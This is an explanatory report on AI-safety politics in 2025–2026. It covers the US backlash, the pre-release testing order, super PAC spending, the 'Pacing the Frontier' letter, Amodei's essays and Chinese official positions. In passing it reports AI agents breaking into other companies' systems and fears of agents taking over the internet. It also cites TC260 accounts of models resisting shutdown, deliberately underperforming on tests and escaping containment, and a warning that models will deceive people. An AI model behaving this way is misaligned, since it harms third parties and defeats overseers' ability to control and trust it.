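Steve Bannon had accused Silicon Valley's leaders of wanting a kind of feudalism with themselves as lords. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conservative conference in September 2025 that AI threatened working people and that the transhumanist hopes of the people building it were incompatible with American ideals. Gebru and Torres had attacked the same hopes from the left. Also in September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release, a stricter requirement than any in California's SB 53.

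Hawley and Bannon therefore wanted some of the same restrictions as the safety camp, mostly for reasons of their own. A person can support such restrictions because they think AI will put truck drivers out of work and corrupt children, without having a view on instrumental convergence. The left had its own version of this anger, and *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) treats the two men as unlikely allies in one backlash.

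The industry's allies responded by trying to persuade conservatives that AI safety was a left-wing cause. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets from around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Attacks on effective altruists, "doomers" and the "woke left" rose sharply right after the resignation. Many came from accounts tied to a16z, industry-backed political groups or the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

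Johnston shows that these accounts joined the attacks, but he found them by searching for people who were making them, so his method can't show how much of the hostility would have existed without these accounts. He also notes that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry.

### The government looks at models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking, which gave the White House its own reason to worry about AI. Officials prepared an executive order on such models, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He refused hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had left his post, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned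 Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. BGR calls it scaled back, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked the day after the cancelled signing. If that was the draft Trump had rejected, Sacks achieved little beyond a twelve-day delay.

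The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create secret tests of how well models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of covered models can then give the government access up to 30 days before release. They don't have to take part, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence or permit, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

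The order's wording hardly contradicts the administration's image. In the opening of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The safety camp had wanted such evaluations for years, though it wanted them to cover loss of control as well as hacking.

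Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were unavailable until 1 July. This intervention conflicted with accelerationist principles. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article on the legal website Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the June order's disclaimer.

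Dislike of Anthropic may explain some of the administration's actions, but it doesn't explain the request to OpenAI. According to Dispatches, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain in February and barred it from government contracts, because it wouldn't let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. The record as a whole looks more like the dominance doctrine than accelerationism. The doctrine holds that whoever controls the strongest AI gains overwhelming power, and a government that believes this will want American companies to move fast but will also want some control over the models they build.

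### Rival campaign committees

The companies and investors had meanwhile been preparing for the elections of November 2026. They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They modeled their effort on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help its allies and defeat its opponents in both parties.

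| Committee or network | Main backers | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Won in safe seats, lost its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked nonprofit), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
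| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' unions | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic campaign veterans | All six of its targets lost |

Most of these details come from *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide for political campaigners. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and federal pre-emption, while Public First wanted binding rules for frontier labs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The $40 million is therefore a poor measure of what reached the campaigns.

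The side that wanted regulation spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million from the industry's side, according to Gage. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million, but its donors became less committed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Brockman withdrew a second $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and that a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving anything.

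The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Although Lasher also supported regulation, Bores's defeat may have frightened other politicians.

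The network was much more cautious in the autumn and spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two other competitive races that the network entered, and it lost both.

Win rates are a bad guide to what any of this money achieved. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together need the same caution. Gage counts eleven wins out of eleven between them, but both committees targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so they beat ten people. Nine were Republicans,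 in a year when Democrats gained over 40 House seats.

Public First is a better test because the network backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it backed who won included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. If its money or message had been decisive, the candidates' party should have mattered less.

### Whether AI decided votes

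Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and journalists disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* both partly credited voters' anger or anxiety about AI. Some Republicans agreed that the issue had hurt them. Sean Spicer (2026), once Trump's press secretary, urged the party to win the issue back through legislation in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests.

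Each side could cite a poll. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that before the election, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. The results are compatible because a voter can consider many issues major but only one the most important. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not come up.

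Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but the more common attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers.

Voters were clearest about data centres, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results are weak evidence of the size of the safety camp, because someone can vote against a data centre over electricity bills without ever having thought about losing control of AI. The votes may still slow AI down. Hashim reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

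Hashim also expected the new Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign them. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) were less sure that the winners would stay together. Moderates and left-wingers had both won seats by attacking the AI industry without having to agree on what to do about it.

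## Company leaders and staff call for a slower pace in 2026

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as Semafor noted in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). In 2026 several of them asked for limits on their own work. They called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

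### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after the disclosure, over a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, because its competitors would keep going. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

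The signers weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Governments could build the tools and never use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Some who signed the letter could still accept AI progressing faster than it does today. Dean Ball, who had attacked the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He supported a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He didn't have to change his mind about AI to sign, because the request was much milder than the ban he had opposed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic also signed, and he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Mowshowitz quotes both men in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

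Some readers thought it asked for more than it did. In August Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own scientists wanted "a pause button", and demanded that they pause immediately. The companies' earlier promises supported his demand better. In 2025 OpenAI had said that if its AI reached a critical threshold, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had just declared that a new model was over that threshold. It locked the model down but had no interest in a long pause.

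### How many employees signed

The number of signatures rose from 1,171 in an early version of the page to 1,224 the day after publication, and Willison gives a count of 1,324 for 2 August. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, so the number could not grow like that of a public petition.

On the evening of 28 July the researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the letter's page for the company's name and divided the result by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the figures:

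| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough. LinkedIn leaves out employees without a profile and includes former employees who haven't updated theirs. The page also gives commenters' employers, so a text search may count some commenters twice.

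The figure for Google is the least reliable. Several signers gave their employer simply as Google, which has well over 100,000 employees, so the 10,219 that Trask divided by must be the headcount of DeepMind or something close to it. Dividing by all of Google's staff would have put the share below 0.2%.

LinkedIn's totals also include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. If 450 of 1,500 Anthropic researchers had signed, for example, the share among researchers would be 30%, even though the company's overall share was under 10%. Researchers probably did sign at a higher rate than other staff, since Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

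The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the percentages. OpenAI would match Anthropic's share only if it had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. But Anthropic's higher share doesn't prove that its employees were more worried. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter, so they risked little by signing.

OpenAI endorsed the letter too, and Altman said the company had helped to shape its language. Signing it is therefore weaker evidence of strong feeling than signing the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, whose signers were criticising their employers and in some cases hid their names. The 96% of staff who didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier" may have disagreed with it or never seen it.

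### Military use and open weights

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders not to let the government use their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing without human oversight. Engadget reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

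About twice as many people at Google had signed the military letter as had signed "Pacing the Frontier" when Trask counted. At OpenAI, 350 people had signed the pacing letter and probably fewer than 100 had signed the military one. Employees could sign the military letter anonymously, and about half did. The organisers of the two letters may also have reached different parts of each company, so the counts don't reliably measure whether each company's staff feared weapons or superintelligence more.

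Microsoft led the other letter of that summer, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July. The 235 companies and organisations that signed it included Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology in too few hands. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

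Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter. Three days later it said it had never asked for a ban on open weights, but it wanted the government to stop industrial-scale distillation. According to Willison, OpenAI added its name after publication, so it supported both July letters. The two positions are consistent as long as the best open models stay well behind the frontier. If they catch up, pacing becomes much harder, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep improving it while the large companies wait.

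### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September brought the argument to a far larger audience. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Several well-known researchers supported his warning about extinction. In 2022, Paul Christiano had expected AI to speed up gradually. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano was already in the safety camp, but he had become much more worried about the next few years.

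On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI was helping to build its successors, and since about the summer this had made progress drastically faster. He also thought that agents as badly aligned as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. In 6 to 12 months, he feared, such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

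1. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that somebody can check whether they keep their safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

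Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expected researchers to learn much more from the models of 2026, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His point about alignment research is reasonable, but it applies much less to the second and third steps, because diplomats and lawyers don't need a capable model to work out how countries could check each other's data centres. If somebody had started that work in 2023, "Pacing the Frontier" might not have had to call for it.

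Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Amodei later said the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

### The second essay and the waiting period

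By 30 November Congress had passed no law on any of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed one that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The most unusual proposal was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. This would limit recursive self-improvement even if AI did all the research. If the rest of the work took no time, a company could still develop only six generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond extrapolated the trend in release dates to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Few people would bet on that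 date, but the wait would matter most if models did come out that quickly.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for models that advance the frontier. By the same calculation, this version would allow 26 generations a year.

Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It probably slowed the field much less than it slowed Anthropic, because it didn't bind any other company.

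Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they wanted companies to prove their safeguards before each new level. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they couldn't understand it. Brockman's involvement was more surprising than Altman's, because he had given $25 million to the campaign network that wanted light regulation. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

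### The argument about China

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's first essay within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

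Trump soon went further. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reported that Chinese state media, meanwhile, called the proposed slowdown an American plan to contain China.

Like Trump, Amodei didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he supported export controls on chips. But they disagreed about whether America could risk waiting. If Chinese companies were six months behind and didn't wait themselves, two 90-day delays could use up the whole lead. Amodei's plan therefore depended on export controls slowing China down, or on China agreeing to slow down too. Trump's position assumed that the winner could control what it had built, though the people closest to winning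 had just said they might not be able to.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, questioned the idea that nobody can stop alone. He thought the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. He also said that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Nobody has tested this, since Anthropic's six-week delay was far too short to show whether competitors would copy it.

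### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. He argued that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but businesses that adapt small models for their own use can't. He is right that fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies. A team of evaluators that costs $5 million a year would use 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million.

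A law can avoid the problem by covering only the largest developers, as California's SB 53 does. VandeHei and Allen mention the reply that small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. But anyone who says this is asking to regulate the companies Sacks wants to protect, which partly concedes his argument.

Two details of Amodei's proposal fit the accusation badly. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Anthropic would still gain commercially from some of its other requests, such as a crackdown on distillation.

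Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). It would have been odd for Anthropic to arrange this, because Coxon accused the company of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge. Companies might be talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only they can meet. He thinks all three are false, partly because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also points to people who made sacrifices for their opinions, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company when he left in 2024.

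This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that sincere people will write fair rules. Some critics object to Amodei's role without doubting his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

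The 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement had also blamed the race on the profit motive. People in the ethics camp can therefore support legal limits on AI companies while objecting to those companies designing the limits.

### Critics who wanted more

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected most to its tone. It begins by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", but he said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or over 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

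He also thought "emerging risks" had a double meaning. An ordinary reader would take it to mean incidents like OpenAI's in July, while many signers meant AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. He is probably right about the number of signers, but a government could do what the letter literally asked by funding research into monitoring, without ever slowing AI development.

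The larger disagreement is about whether safety-minded people should be building frontier models at all. In 2025 Max Tegmark described the safety camp as split between people who wanted to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who didn't want to race. He had personally invited the heads of the American frontier labs to sign that year's call for a prohibition, but none did. In his experience, the first group preferred voluntary commitments, while the second wanted binding standards like those for medicines. By November 2026 Amodei no longer fitted this pattern, because he wanted binding law, including the power to block training, but was still building frontier models.

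Amodei defends this combination with what he calls a race to the top. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate for superintelligence.

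Critics could also use Amodei's account of recruitment to argue for leaving the labs. If companies change their practices because a few candidates reject them, they might change much more if the best candidates rejected every company. But that could leave the companies with the staff who worry least. According to VandeHei and Allen, by late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

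## Positions in China and other non-Western countries, 2017 to 2026

When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese officials attacked his plan to hold China back. They could hardly attack his fear of losing control of AI, because Xi Jinping had expressed a similar fear two months earlier. The American camps only partly match the positions in China. Some Chinese scientists share the safety camp's beliefs, but they advise the government instead of campaigning against it. State bodies treat safety as part of a plan for development and security. Companies mostly want people to use their models, and many give them away as open weights.

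### The 2017 plan and the Bletchley Declaration

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over a trillion yuan. The council also promised to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" can mean several things, and in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. The 2017 wording is therefore poor evidence that anyone in government feared a rogue superintelligence.

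Chinese diplomats were more explicit by 2023. That July Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international halt, so it had a reason to pick quotations that make an agreement look possible, but it gives a source for each.

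In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on what their companies could build, so signing required very little of China or the United States.

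### The scientists and the International Dialogues

Three Chinese scientists are especially well known abroad for warning of extreme risk. Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, Zhang Ya-Qin founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. He told the Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. Yao warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports that Zhang has listed loss of control and existential risk from AGI among his main concerns.

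These beliefs would put all three in the safety camp in California, but in China some people who hold them advise the government. Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of scientists who became worried in the late 2010s. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. People with this kind of access would risk losing it if they attacked government policy in public, so their statements are better evidence of what they fear than of whether they think China is moving too fast.

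In October 2023 Yao and Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action* describes. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings. At each one, scientists from China and the West agreed on a text:

- Near Oxford in 2023, they asked governments to register the most capable models and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
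- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction (DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) describes both).
- In Venice that September, they called safety a global public good and asked for independent audits and ways to verify developers' claims.
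- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that others could verify and for research into systems that are safe by design.
- In London in 2026, they asked states to cooperate against cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes easier.

The Beijing red line on self-improvement is weaker than it looks, because it forbids only improvement that nobody has authorised. A company can have AI do most of its research without crossing the line, as long as managers approve the work and engineers help. In 2026, however, the fear was about improvement that companies had authorised but could no longer follow.

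By the time they met in London, the scientists had shifted their focus to risks on which governments could agree more easily. They predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state, and they treated loss of control as a challenge that might follow. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants criminals to have such capabilities. A limit on AI self-improvement would be much harder to negotiate because it would restrict the companies on which both governments depend.

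It isn't clear how much influence the meetings have had. A statement quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) credits them with informing policy in many countries, including China. The statement comes from an announcement by the group that hosted the project behind the meetings, so it is not independent evidence.

### What Chinese officials mean by safety

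AI safety rose on the Communist Party's agenda in July 2024, when the leadership included it in a major policy decision, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). A year later the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Concordia AI found the plan's safety proposals detailed but couldn't tell how anyone would carry them out.

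The clearest wording on loss of control comes from TC260, a technical committee that sets cybersecurity standards under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It has published a safety framework every September since 2024. The first version mentioned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in 2025 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

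TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further, stating that AI was already showing a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. Its examples were much the same as those an American safety researcher would have chosen. According to MIRI, it discussed reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests and broke out of containment.

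But the drafters also called innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and they saw no contradiction in this. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by a state research institute, says industry can grow well only if a "safety core" sits inside the "development flywheel". The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which the institute cites, aims to spread AI through the whole economy. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in adoption more than a race to superintelligence. It also leaves little room for the question that divides the American camps, which is what to do if safety requires less development.

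Companies don't have to follow China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it guidance but says regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, an official at the internet regulator's data centre admits that China still needs regular expert tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

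The rules that bind companies mostly concern other things. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese experts and businesses as occupied with model registration, content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low governance priority.

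### Companies and open weights

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Several people at WAIC argued that American chip restrictions can make this worse. That is plausible, since a lab short of computing power has to choose between testing its model and improving it, but the argument is also convenient for companies that want the restrictions lifted.

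Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, are exceptions. Both have spoken publicly about AGI and the need to evaluate its safety, according to CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua. Z.ai also signed the 2025 call for red lines.

Companies disagree about open weights for commercial reasons. Technicians at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told a visitor that their research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted closed models for their higher revenue. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that ByteDance releases some models and keeps others private. In the United States, Mozilla, Meta and some ethics researchers had united around openness against a few dominant companies. In China, openness also serves the state, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models come to depend on them.

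Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that officials may introduce controls based on a model's risk. If they do, outsiders will find it hard to say why because, as Arcesati notes, Beijing also worries about technology leaking abroad, which would justify the same restrictions.

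### Conviction or diplomacy

In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in person and promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In the same speech, published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he praised open source, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

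Specialists read the speech differently. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing took the safety of large models more seriously once China's own models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address what other countries fear. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as the safety camp understands it. She cites an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theoretical journal, which seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. A guest quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the leaders have raised the issue but haven't made up their minds.

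A speech can't do much to settle this, because a diplomat with no private fear of AI might give the same one. Suppose an observer thinks leaders are equally likely to be convinced of the danger or just being diplomatic, and that convinced leaders would give such a speech with a probability of 90% and diplomatic ones with 70%. After hearing it, the observer should put the probability that the leaders are convinced at 56%. A costly act, such as blocking a profitable model over the risk of losing control, would be more informative. If convinced leaders would do that with a probability of 40% and diplomatic ones with 5%, seeing it would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show why another quotation adds little to MIRI's list.

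The technical documents are better evidence than the speeches because TC260 writes for Chinese companies and regulators as well as foreigners, and it had little diplomatic need to discuss models that cheat on evaluations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers, which rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Many of these papers closely follow Western work.

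On this evidence, the concern is probably real among scientists and technical officials, and useful to leaders whether or not they share it. A government can fear losing control of AI and also enjoy presenting itself as the responsible power. As far as outsiders can see, the government has not yet given up any capability because of such fear.

### Chinese reactions to the American slowdown calls

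China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

Much of the anger concerned a real tension in the essay. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing but also wanted export controls that would widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what form cooperation could take on those terms, which from Beijing look like a request to accept second place permanently.

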